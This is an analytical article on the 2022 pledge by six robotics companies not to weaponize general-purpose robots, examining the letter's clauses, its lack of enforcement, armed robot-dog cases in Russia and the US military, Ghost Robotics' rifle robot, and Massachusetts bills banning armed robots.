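# Criticism and limits of the 2022 robot makers' pledge against weaponization

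## What the six companies promised in October 2022

On 6 October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". They promised not to put weapons on their own robots or help others to do so. Boston Dynamics, the American company that led the effort, shared the letter first with Axios, whose article *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes the full text. Critics objected that the promise did not affect governments' existing weapons, could not stop a buyer from adding a gun after delivery, and had no means of enforcement.

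Of the other five signatories, Agility Robotics, also American, makes two-legged warehouse robots. ANYbotics, in Switzerland, makes four-legged inspection robots, and Clearpath Robotics, in Canada, makes wheeled robots for researchers. Open Robotics maintains the Robot Operating System, a free software toolkit that much of the field builds on. Unitree Robotics, in China, sells comparatively cheap robot dogs.

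A robot dog, or quadruped, is a four-legged walking machine that can cross ground where wheels fail. Boston Dynamics' version, Spot, climbs stairs and opens doors. It went on open sale in June 2020 at just under $75,000, according to the CBS News report *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*. In a post that accompanied the letter, Boston Dynamics listed among its public-safety uses detecting hazardous gas, inspecting suspicious packages and unexploded bombs, search and rescue, and checking buildings after a fire. Factories and research laboratories buy it too. Such a robot is "general-purpose" because the maker sells a mobile base and the customer chooses what it carries, such as a camera, a gas sensor or an arm. This design also makes it easy to attach a weapon. A person can steer the robot from a distance, or it can find its own way, and an armed robot may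 walk autonomously while a person aims and fires the weapon. The signatories objected to weapons on both remotely operated and autonomous robots.

Ventresca (2022), in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*, recalled that Boston Dynamics won a contract of nearly $10 million in 2012 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before Google, SoftBank and Hyundai in turn pushed the company towards commercial products. Police forces were also customers, though the New York Police Department cancelled a $94,000 lease of Spot in 2021 after a public outcry.

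### Why they wrote it

The signatories blamed "a small number of people" for "makeshift efforts to weaponize commercially available robots", without naming anyone. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) described viral videos of high-powered guns on legged robots, some with details of how to fit them, and noted that several signatories' own products appeared in such footage. The best-known video, from Russia that July, showed a gun firing from a Unitree robot. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF had infuriated Boston Dynamics by putting a paintball gun on a Spot and letting the public control it over the internet, Daily Dot reported. The same article presented the letter as a dig at Ghost Robotics, a rival that had shown a rifle-carrying robot dog at an army trade show. However, "makeshift" fits the work of hobbyists better than a product displayed at a trade show.

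The letter was both a promise and a first step in lobbying, and the companies were open about their commercial interest. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that if society was to accept the technology, "the public needs to know they can trust it", and he asked for policy against "bad actors". A company spokesperson told Contreras (2022), in *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*, that "strength in numbers" might draw policymakers to the subject.

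### The letter, clause by clause

The companies' commitments take up one paragraph of four sentences. In the first and firmest, they promise that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they write for advanced robots. This binds all six without condition, but its scope is narrower than the title suggests. "Our" leaves out parent companies such as Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has a subsidiary that builds tanks, and did not sign. A machine that a signatory designed for combat from the start would arguably not count as general-purpose. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than the others because a company that sells armed robots has to show them to buyers, and a catalogue entry or procurement record would be good evidence of a breach.

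In the same sentence the companies added that they "will not support others to do so". "Support" could mean anything from designing a gun mount to repairing a robot whose owner has already armed it. If a signatory sells an unarmed robot to an army that fits a rifle to it a year later, whether the signatory supported weaponization probably depends on whether it knew of the plan. The evidence for that would be in emails, contracts and service records that outsiders rarely see. Further down, the six companies urge the rest of the industry to pledge "not to build, authorize, support, or enable" the arming of such robots, but their own promise does not include "authorize" or "enable".

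The customer-review clause is softer. It says, "When possible, we will carefully review our customers' intended applications", and each signatory decides for itself when a review is possible. A review of intentions catches only buyers who state them truthfully, and it misses anyone who gets the robot second-hand. Most people who use Open Robotics' software download it free and never become customers. J.D. Simkins of Military Times, writing in Air Force Times the following week, called "when possible" the key and "skepticism-inducing" phrase, and pointed to the armed Unitree robot in the July video. His further remark that skeptics might expect just such a declaration from a company preparing to arm its robots is a jibe rather than evidence, but his doubt about the phrase is fair. Boston Dynamics wrote in its post that it works closely with prospective customers to understand their plans and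 stays in touch after the sale. Outsiders cannot tell from the letter how well that works, because no signatory promised to publish how many orders it examines or refuses.

The companies also pledged "to explore the development of technological features" that might reduce the risk. Such features could include software that recognises an unapproved attachment and stops the robot, but the companies named no feature and set no date. A single meeting on the subject would fulfil this pledge, and it would be hard to detect if a company had not done even that.

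In the government-use clause, the signatories wrote that they "are not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use for defence and law enforcement. The clause places no duty on anyone, so no one can breach it. It matters because of what it exempts, and Ghost Robotics' business with governments is a concrete case in the argument over how far that exemption extends.

After these four sentences, the companies called on policymakers to promote safe use and prohibit misuse, and on every "organization, developer, researcher, and user" in robotics to make similar pledges. Neither appeal binds its audience. The first does commit the signatories to something outsiders can check by looking for bills and testimony, and there are some in Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics' home state. The Boston Globe's *Mass. bill proposed to ban sales and operation of weaponized robots* (2023) described a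 proposal to outlaw the manufacture, sale or operation of a robot or drone with a weapon attached, with exemptions for the US military, defence contractors and police bomb squads. Brendan Schulman, then Boston Dynamics' vice president of policy, linked the bill to the six-company letter in a statement published by the ACLU of Massachusetts. Representative Lindsay Sabadosa filed another version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), and The Robot Report recorded that a Boston Dynamics lawyer testified for its Senate counterpart. A law of this kind would apply to people who never signed the pledge, including buyers who attach guns to robots themselves.

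### No one to enforce it

Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* called the letter "non-binding", and its text supports that description. The signatories appointed no monitor, accepted no duty to report and set no penalty. They agreed on no way to investigate a company suspected of breaking the pledge, hear its defence or remove it as a signatory. They also did not define a weapon. In ordinary use, to weaponize a robot is to attach a weapon to it or adapt its software to use one. That definition clearly covers a robot fitted with a rifle but leaves many other cases unclear.

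That last gap led to a dispute inside Boston Dynamics in May 2026. According to Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, the company had agreed to sell Spot robots to a police supplier that would equip them with "flash-bangs", grenades that stun people with light and noise. A former employee said the internal ethics committee had at first approved the sale, partly because the devices could make a standoff safer for officers. Staff objected at a companywide meeting because they feared the robots might be used against protesters. A spokesperson replied that the terms of the deal barred protest control and limited the robots to cases such as armed or barricaded suspects. The company still dropped the sale, because it risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". The public learned of the episode from former employees.

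The signatories had anticipated part of the criticism. "We understand that our commitment alone is not enough to fully address these risks", they wrote, and gave this as their reason for turning to lawmakers. After that honest concession, it would be unfair to accuse them of claiming to have solved the problem. But the concession does not explain why they left out steps they could take without waiting for a legislature, such as publishing a yearly count of refused orders or agreeing on what a weapon is.

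### What a promise can do without enforcement

A company can still give effect to a public promise by writing it into its contracts. By June 2020, more than two years before the letter, Boston Dynamics already required buyers to agree not to arm Spot. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of 11 December 2025, include among the prohibited uses intentionally using the robot "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon", or to harm or intimidate a person or an animal. A buyer who breaks this rule loses the warranty and the contract's protection against claims for indirect damages. The software licence ends at once, and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". Before the first delivery, American police and public-safety buyers must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot, and the policy should cover weaponization.

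Customers who rent face stricter conditions. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), like a version from December 2025, lets the company keep ownership of the robot and inspect it on ten days' written notice. The company may also act on credible information that a customer intends to break a material term, and it may repossess the robot "wherever found" after a default. The open letter has no such sanctions, but they depend on the company finding out and being willing to act against a paying customer.

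The sale of Spot robots to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in 2026 showed the weakness. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics restated its ban on weapons but did not answer when asked what happens if a customer violates it. In its published principles, the company promises only "appropriate measures". Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* that if agents used the robots to herd migrants, the checks in that moment would be the operator's restraint, the network settings that the government chose and later legal accountability, "not a vendor override". His example involved no weapon, but the same reasoning applies to armed robots. Even a company with the right to disable a robot must first learn of the misuse and then reach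 the machine, and by then the harm may be over. The threat of losing software and support should be a stronger deterrent to a police department that wants to keep its robots running for years than to someone who needs one for an afternoon.

The companies also have a reputation to protect, with employees as well as customers. Boston Dynamics gave up the flash-bang sale within days of the staff's protest, although it would have opened a new stream of revenue. Nearly 300 employees, out of at least 1,400, signed a petition against the ICE contract, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026). Management kept that $1.3 million sale of four robots and told staff that customers must obey terms that forbid weaponization, harm and intimidation. The robots carry an arm, a thermal camera and sensors for explosives,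 but no weapon. The pledge seems to have given employees much more influence over management when they objected to a grenade than when they objected to the customer.

### The pledge in 2026

Boston Dynamics still holds the policy. In its ethical principles, the company rules out working with anyone who wants to use its robots "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems", but welcomes government customers who accept the same limits. In September 2026, a spokesperson cited the open letter by name to FedScoop.

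The norm has not visibly spread. The 2022 letter ended with an invitation to join, and Ventresca noted at the time that Tesla and Ghost Robotics had not signed. Four years later the spokesperson still counted five co-signers besides Boston Dynamics. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the copy of the letter on ANYbotics' website, listed the original six names in July 2026. Legislation has moved slowly too. In November 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was still setting out what a ban on armed police robots would need to contain (Guariglia, 2026, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*).

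Some of the companies have changed hands or leaders since they signed. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in December 2022, and Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. Boston Dynamics still belongs to Hyundai, but Playter has left, and Rohit Prasad, formerly head scientist for AI at Amazon, became chief executive on 7 October 2026 (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*). The letter has no provision for a change of owner, so the new management decides whether to keep the promise. Unitree is still listed as a signatory, although armed Unitree robots have since appeared in Chinese military exercises.

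## Guns added by buyers: the Russian robot dogs of 2022

The best-known example of the "makeshift" arming that the signatories complained about appears in a video posted on 22 March 2022 to the YouTube account of Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born entrepreneur whose company, Hoversurf, develops hoverbikes. In it, a robot dog walks around a snowy shooting range and fires a submachine gun at targets. The video went viral on Twitter that July. In August, a second armed robot dog appeared at a Russian arms fair. Observers traced both robots to Unitree, which signed the letter in October.

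### The robot on the shooting range

No reporter examined the first robot in person. VICE's *Robot Dog Not So Cute With Submachine Gun Strapped to Its Back* ruled out Boston Dynamics' Spot because the feet, ports and front looked different. The feet, ports and joint covers matched a Unitree robot on sale for about $3,000 on AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace. The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range* called the two "extremely similar" but allowed that Atamanov might have used a comparable model. Dozens of Spot imitations were on the market, so another manufacturer may have made the robot, but it was most likely a Unitree. The evidence connecting Atamanov to the robot is stronger. He had posted a picture of it on Facebook the day before the video, under the name "Skynet", and in February he had posed with a seemingly identical one in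 Moscow.

The clip is weak evidence of a Russian army project. The robot wore a Russian flag and a wolf's-head patch like those of Russian special forces, and it walked past an armoured vehicle. But VICE pointed out that anyone can buy such a patch online. The War Zone could not establish where Atamanov had filmed. It thought the gun was either a Vityaz, a Russian submachine gun, or the civilian version, the Saiga 9, which Atamanov appeared to fire in a 2019 video.

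The barrel also climbed as the gun fired, and the robot needed a moment to recover its balance. VICE thought it more likely that someone off camera was firing the gun remotely than that the robot was firing by itself, but the footage is inconclusive.

### The M-81 at Army-2022

On 15 August 2022, a little-known company, Machine Intellect, showed a robot dog with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back at Army-2022, the Russian Defence Ministry's arms fair outside Moscow. The company called it the M-81 and told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the robot could aim and shoot, carry weapons, stand guard and deliver medicine. In the public demonstration it walked, sat and approached the spectators, but no one fired the launcher.

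A black fabric cover hid most of the robot's body, but The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog* identified it as Unitree's Go1, a companion robot priced at $2,700 to $3,500, by its octagonal head and the front cameras visible through the cloth. The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) reached the same conclusion from the position of the "eyes", the silver colour and the proportions. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022), Machine Intellect did not comment on the resemblance, and its spokesperson attributed the doglike shape to "bionics", design modelled on animals. The Insider also found in the Russian company register that Machine Intellect had existed only since April and gave an ordinary apartment building in St Petersburg as its address, which makes a home-grown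 robot even less plausible. The identification is very likely right, but it depends on appearance, and nobody has published a serial number or purchase record.

The M-81 was a poor weapon. The Go1 is rated to carry 3 kg. The Insider puts the launcher's weight at 4.7 kg with its grenade, and The Moscow Times at up to 3 kg, so it would use all of the robot's capacity or exceed it. The robot may have managed the demonstration because the launcher was empty. Unitree advertised up to four hours of battery life, but customers reported between 30 minutes and a couple of hours. The Russian importer advised walking the robot only "in sunny weather" because it had too little protection against water and dust. Bloggers who had put firearms on a Go1 found that it could fall over from the recoil, or simply from carrying the gun, and that it struggled most with an assault rifle. They did not try a rocket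 launcher, and the M-81's has fairly mild recoil for its type. The War Zone doubted that the robot could withstand the shot or even aim.

These are mostly the faults of a cheap model, and they would matter more to an army than to someone who wanted to frighten or hurt a person at close range. They are also temporary, since in July 2022, a month before the fair, Unitree showed a larger robot, the B1, that could carry up to 80 kg and enter water.

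### Why the pledge does not reach the buyer

Unitree did not breach the pledge in either Russian case, because it had not yet signed. Signing earlier would probably have changed nothing. No evidence from either case suggests that Unitree armed the robots, helped anyone to do so or knew what the buyers intended. A company could keep every promise in the letter and still have buyers mount guns on its robots.

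Critics argue that a maker loses physical control of a robot when it ships. The buyer can resell it to someone the maker doesn't know, and whoever ends up with it can attach a weapon without the maker's parts, software or consent. The Go1's route into Russia shows how quickly a robot can become hard to trace. A website called Robosobaka sold the robot there, and its parent company was a large supplier of computers to Russia's interior and emergencies ministries, with contracts worth at least 2 billion roubles over four years. Nothing links that shop to Atamanov or the M-81. But a manufacturer that fills an order from such a reseller learns the reseller's name and little about who will eventually use the robot.

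When the letter came out, Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* argued that the commitment "really doesn’t mean much once the robots leave their facilities". Gizmodo thought that a promise not to work with police or armed forces would have prevented more harm, and it saw the letter as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves without giving up any business. The first criticism fits the Russian cases well, but the proposed promise would not have stopped Atamanov, a private individual, from buying a $3,000 robot online.

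In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot they had rigged with explosives, so improvised weapons on robots are not always stunts. The ACLU of Florida described this as the first and only use of deadly force by robot in the United States. The robot ran on wheels and belonged to a police force, but its owner, too, had turned it into a weapon after buying it.

### What a maker could still do

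In the letter, the companies commit to reviewing customers' intended applications "when possible", and whether it is possible depends largely on the robot's price. In 2020 a Spot cost as much as about 25 of the robots that VICE found on AliExpress, so Boston Dynamics can afford to talk to each buyer. A company that sells robots for $3,000 through marketplaces and resellers has little margin to pay for an interview and often has no direct contact with the customer. Unitree probably has the least control over its buyers of any hardware maker among the signatories, whatever its intentions.

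Selling Spot directly did not stop a buyer from arming it either. In MSCHF's 2021 event "Spot's Rampage", members of the public used the robot to fire paintballs in an art gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned this "provocative use" and any portrayal of its technology "that promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". It said provocative art could prompt useful discussion, but that this piece "fundamentally misrepresents Spot". The event took place more than a year before the companies promised to review their customers, and it showed that a buyer with a clear plan to arm the robot could get one.

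Licence terms give a company grounds to act against a buyer who accepted them. They are less useful against a second owner who never agreed to them, or against someone abroad whom the company would have to find and sue.

Remote disabling would be a stronger sanction, provided that the robot still connects to its maker and the maker knows which one to stop. But other people might also be able to disable the robot. Hackers discovered that they could intercept the Go1's signal and immobilise the robot with a cheap handheld remote control. That might be welcome if the robot were armed, but a vandal could use the same weakness to halt one searching a collapsed building. A maker that builds in a stop command has to prevent others from using it for as long as the robot is in service.

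The signatories also promised to explore technical safeguards. Software that rejects unapproved attachments would have to distinguish a gun from any other load of the same weight, which is hard when customers routinely add their own equipment. Image recognition might help, but false alarms would stop legitimate work. Such features could plausibly deter a casual owner, but a determined one has the robot at home and unlimited time to get around them.

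### Making it a crime

The companies reply that they asked for laws because of this gap. When Boston Dynamics announced its support for the Massachusetts bill against armed robots, it cited "makeshift efforts to weaponize" them and said the law would protect the public and bring stability to a young market. This reasonably answers the charge that a maker cannot control its buyers, since a criminal ban also covers second-hand owners.

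The bill has become much harsher since its first version. In 2023 it carried fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to Wessling (2023), in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*. *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), the text that reached the House floor in May 2026, would make it a crime to knowingly "manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate" a robot with a weapon on it. The word "modify" covers a buyer who adds a gun. A first offence would bring a prison sentence of 18 months to five years, with at least 18 months served, and a fourth would bring 10 to 15 years. The bill would also forbid using any robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone, and would let people sue over violations.

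The US military and its contractors remain exempt, and so is the Massachusetts National Guard. The state attorney general could grant waivers to others, including for educational or entertainment projects, so a future "Spot's Rampage" might be legal with permission. Another waiver covers developing technology to detect or prevent unauthorised weaponization, which the signatories promised to explore. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Read literally, that wording does not permit what the Dallas police did.

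Unlike the letter, the bill defines a weapon. The term covers any device "designed to threaten" people or to kill, incapacitate or injure them. This may not cover the flamethrower robot dogs that have been on sale in the United States since 2024, which a business arms before selling them. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentioned sellers of flamethrower-equipped robots among the risks behind the bill. The version the Massachusetts Legislature received in January 2025 named flamethrowers in its list of weapons, but the May 2026 text does not. The list is open-ended, so a court could still include them, but a seller could argue that the device was designed to burn brush or melt snow.

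The bill would impose no duties on companies that sell unarmed robots, such as screening customers, supervising resellers or building in safeguards, so it is easy for robot makers to support. The law would work best against people who film themselves, because they supply the evidence. Representative Michael Day, who presented the bill to the House, gave two examples of a more serious danger: a Tennessee man arrested in 2024 while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager sentenced in May 2026 for planning to bomb a pride parade by drone. The authorities caught both without such a law. The main change would be that police could act against an armed robot before they can prove what its owner meant to do with it.

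The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026 (Athol Daily News, 2026), and it went to the Senate's budget committee, where it remained in September, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Meanwhile, on 23 July, the Senate added a similar ban to a $575 million economic development package and sent the package back to the House (Massachusetts Senate, *Economic Development Bill*, 2026). The Senate had tried this before, adopting a robotics amendment to an economic bill in July 2024 (Office of Senator Michael Moore, *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences*, 2024), but the attempt failed and supporters had to file the proposal again the next year. This time lawmakers had longer to agree, because new rules allowed them to vote on negotiated bills after the usual deadline of 31 July (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). Neither chamber held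 a recorded vote in the last full week of November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026), and the ban had not been confirmed as enacted by early December.

In July 2026, Mintz considered Massachusetts further along with this type of legislation than any other state. California had come closest in 2024, when both chambers of its legislature unanimously approved a bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict useful police robots too much. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* described a New York proposal aimed at private citizens and a Montana one that would have covered local police as well. Even if passed, a state law would apply only within that state, and Atamanov's video and the M-81 both came from outside the United States or from places that no one has identified.

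## Ghost Robotics' rifle-carrying robot and the exception for governments

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that sells largely to armed forces, worked openly with a gunmaker, whereas buyers in the Russian cases had apparently armed a robot without its maker's help. In October 2021, a year before the letter, Ghost showed its Vision 60 robot dog with a rifle on its back at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. The company did not sign the letter. Whether the letter's exemption for states' "existing technologies" covers such a robot depends largely on what "existing" means.

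### The rifle and its makers

SWORD, a firearms company in Nevada, built the weapon and called it the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, or SPUR. It fires 6.5 mm Creedmoor cartridges, and SWORD claimed it was precise at up to 1,200 metres. According to SWORD Defense (2021), a trained service member controls the rifle from a protected position over a secure wireless link, and can load the first round, fire, clear the chamber and switch the gun to safe. SWORD said the rifle could not engage a target without the operator. The company said it was meant to protect troops in dangerous jobs, such as going first into a building, and was "not intended for commercial applications".

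In *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021), Jiren Parikh, Ghost's chief executive at the time, agreed that a person controlled the weapon and said "there is no autonomy or AI". He said customers chose the robot because it could climb stairs and cross rough ground to reach a firing position. Ghost later told Popular Science that the robot itself had limited autonomy for avoiding obstacles and following a route (*Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*).

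Ghost Robotics distanced itself slightly from the rifle, telling The War Zone that it had not supplied the product card describing the weapon's capabilities (*Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*). But Popular Science reported that the company's own display listed "lethality" as a use, alongside base patrols and bomb disposal. In 2020, Parikh had told Digital Trends that killer robots were not on the company's road map and that he had never heard of a government wanting to use its robots for weapons (*Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*).

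SWORD acknowledged that reactions to the display ranged "from excitement to apprehension". Parikh complained that the same show had plenty of armed robots on wheels and tracks, and thought people had singled out his because it resembled an animal. He had a point about the attention, but legs also let a robot carry a weapon upstairs and through houses. The signatories later cited access to places "where people live and work" as one of their reasons for concern.

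Daniel Koditschek, the University of Pennsylvania professor whose laboratory developed the technology that Ghost built on, published an open letter in 2021 demanding that the company stop mentioning his lab. He wrote that its work "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". He later softened his view, and *In the GRASP of Death* (2026), an article in the Penn student publication 34th Street Magazine, quotes him as "quite comfortable" with Ghost's position. He reasoned that the company had no more control over what military laboratories did with its machines than a car company has over how its cars are used. The comparison works for a robot that an army arms later, but less well for SPUR, which Ghost exhibited with a sniper rifle attached.

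### Ghost's case against the pledge

Parikh had said that Ghost would not dictate to governments how they used its robots, but that it did limit whom it sold to. The company answered the letter directly in a web page, *Robots in the Real World*. Ghost applauded "the spirit of this letter" but objected that the signatories never defined "general purpose". It argued that in a democracy the elected government should set policy, and that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already covers remotely operated and partly autonomous weapons, while the State Department controls which foreign customers can buy American technology. Ghost wrote the page in 2024 or later, so these may not be the reasons it had in 2022.

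Gavin Kenneally, the co-founder who succeeded Parikh, was more direct about arming customers' robots. He told 34th Street Magazine that supporting American and allied governments "may mean weaponized payloads on the robots" to keep troops out of harm's way.

Ghost is right about the missing definition, and its own product shows why it matters. Japan's Self-Defense Forces used Ghost's robots to scout evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake, and a Canadian nuclear laboratory used one to map radiation. Such varied work makes the robot look general-purpose, yet Ghost could argue that the version with a rifle is a military product. Ghost's appeal to elected government is weaker. The Pentagon's directive does not bind allied armies or American police forces. A government that permits a weapon also does not oblige a company to help build it, and Boston Dynamics, which operates under the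 same American laws, refuses to do so.

### Display, trial and fielding

A trade-show display is not evidence that any army wants the product. Parikh expected official approval to take years, and told Neumann, in *Give a dog a gun*, that armed use would be "primarily" for special forces. The robots already in service carried sensors. In *Kenneally Testimony*, Kenneally (2023) told a House subcommittee that the Vision 60 guarded the perimeters of eight US Air Force bases. He listed cameras and chemical and radiation detectors among its payloads, but no weapons.

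In July 2023 an official told Roaten that the Army had experimented with an M4A1 carbine on the Vision 60 and was exploring the XM7, its new infantry rifle (*US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*). The Army hoped to make the robots cheap enough to risk in battle in place of soldiers.

In May 2024 an executive at Onyx Industries, a weapons supplier, said that Marine Forces Special Operations Command (MARSOC) had two Vision 60s with Onyx guns and was using them for tunnel work and perimeter security, which suggested that they had been fielded. The next day MARSOC told Altman and Parken (2024, *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*) that it was evaluating the robots and "not fielding this capability at this time". MARSOC is probably the more reliable source, since Onyx had a product to sell, although a special-operations command also has reasons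 to be discreet. By Onyx's description, its system was more autonomous than the 2021 rifle because it could detect people, vehicles and drones, lock on to them and alert an operator, who decided whether to fire.

That August the Army demonstrated a rifle-carrying Vision 60 as a defence against drones at Fort Drum in New York (Trevithick, 2024, *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*). In September it tested what appears to be the same gun system in Saudi Arabia, where the gun engaged several static ground targets, according to *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). The Army later clarified that the Saudi test was not an anti-drone test. A spokesman for its development command had earlier cautioned that such demonstrations "don't necessarily represent or result in formal service-wide research programs or investments".

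The caution still held at the end of 2025. In *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV*, Kenneally told Roaten that the US military had no formal requirement for four-legged robots, the statement of need that normally precedes a large purchase. He expected new funding from the development command in 2026. In April 2026, Ghost said it had shipped more than 1,000 robots since 2015 (The Robot Report, *Look back on 10 years of legged robots with Ghost Robotics*, 2026). *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) lists US special forces among Ghost's customers. Neither fact shows that anyone bought armed robots, and no US service appears to have moved an armed robot dog from trials into regular use.

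The evidence from abroad is weaker. 34th Street Magazine described a 2023 Israeli television segment in which Vision 60 robots fired assault rifles, and wrote that the robots operate in Gaza. The footage shows robots firing into the distance, which does not establish that Israel has used armed robots in combat.

### What "existing technologies" covers

On a narrow reading, the government-use clause covers only what states were already using in October 2022. That includes armed ground robots, which Military Times (2022) noted days after the letter were already well established. Digital Trends traced them back to Hermes, a robot that went to Afghanistan in 2002 and could carry a grenade launcher and a shotgun. On a broad reading, the clause covers any armed robot that a state adopts at any time. Ventresca read it roughly that way, writing that the companies still saw a use for weaponized robots,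 "just not by private citizens and companies".

The word "existing" favours the narrow reading, since the signatories would not have needed it if they had meant whatever states might adopt. They also said only that they were "not taking issue" with these technologies, which describes their attitude to other people's equipment. A signatory still may not arm its own robots for an army, because the promise not to do so contains no exception for government customers. But the signatories gave no date or examples, so a company that wants to keep a defence ministry's business could treat any weapon as "existing" once the ministry has it.

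Ghost had exhibited its rifle-carrying robot by October 2022, but no government had publicly adopted it. On the narrow reading of the exception, the signatories can still object to the robot, and their appeal to the whole industry not to build such machines applies to Ghost. On the broad reading, they would have to drop their objection once an army adopted it, and would then be urging Ghost not to make a robot they did not mind the army using.

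The clause makes no difference to an unarmed Spot that opens a door for armed police, because the signatories' promise does not apply to a robot with no weapon attached. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists the New York and Los Angeles police among the forces that have adopted Spot. The robot might still contribute to a death. Neumann argued that a robot which locates targets for others to shoot can be as lethal as an armed one, and noted that Spot had joined a two-day French army reconnaissance exercise in 2021. Michael Perry, a Boston Dynamics vice president, defended keeping people out of danger but said the company needed to understand military use better. At a police standoff, the same robot could also prevent a shooting by showing officers that the person inside is unarmed.

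Within weeks of the letter, San Francisco considered letting its police kill with robots. A new state law required local authorities to set policies on military-grade police equipment, and the city's police asked the Board of Supervisors, its council, to allow lethal robots when lives were at imminent risk and officers had no better option. The police cited the 2016 Dallas killing as a precedent. They had 12 working robots that they could fit with explosives, according to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023). In late November the supervisors approved the policy in the first of two votes, but after a week of protest, including a letter from 51 organisations, they sent it back to committee. Opponents feared needless violence, above all against Black and Hispanic residents, whom police had shot at higher rates than white residents.

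Carpenter did not name a signatory as the maker of any of the 12 robots, so the companies' own conduct was not at issue. Bomb-disposal robots were an existing police technology, but killing with one was hardly an established use. The signatories exempted technologies without mentioning new uses of them, so the narrow reading gives no clear answer. On the broad reading, a second vote in favour would have been enough to exempt the robots. The episode gives Ghost some support, since an elected body set the limit and reversed itself within about a week. It did so because state law had forced the police to ask in public. The Army and the Marines held no comparable public vote before their trials. SWORD's president told Carpenter that the armed Vision 60 was only for military clients and "many, many years" away from police use, if it ever got there.

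On 9 September 2023, at Twentynine Palms in California, Marines and scientists from the Office of Naval Research fired an M72 anti-tank rocket launcher from what they called a "robotic goat". Bray (2023), in *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*, quoted an officer as saying that a Marine could stay behind cover while the weapon moved closer to its target. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* used the official pictures to identify the goat as a Unitree Go1, the same cheap model that observers had recognised under the Russian M-81. The launcher looked like a training version that fires a small 21 mm rocket, and the robot stayed still between sandbags. Vice reported that a Marine in the video called it a test platform and "not what we would issue to Marines". The Marines are unlikely to buy Go1s for this purpose, and in June 2026 the Pentagon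 added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the US military's future use of the company's technology.

Unitree had signed the letter eleven months before the test, but there is no evidence that it broke its promise. Anyone could order a Go1 from Amazon, and nothing suggests that Unitree knew what the Marines planned or helped them. Still, a government had put a weapon on a consumer robot, with a GoPro camera beside it, which is what the signatories had complained about hobbyists doing. On the narrow reading, the exemption does not cover the armed robot, because the launcher and the robot both existed in 2022 but no state was known to use them together. On the broad reading, the exemption does cover it, so the same modification is a danger when a hobbyist makes it and acceptable when a Marine does.

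### The critics and the reply

Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill* accused the companies of hedging, because the technologies they exempted were "a key part of the problem". Its examples included American drone strikes in Yemen and Israeli turrets that fire sponge-tipped bullets. Much of this is a complaint about governments, which no robot maker could answer by changing its own sales policy. Vice's point that an unarmed robot can help to kill people is stronger, because the companies do supply those robots. Boston Dynamics replied that it had "made a broader commitment not to weaponize any of our robots, period". That policy binds only one of the six signatories and does not rule out unarmed support for armed forces.

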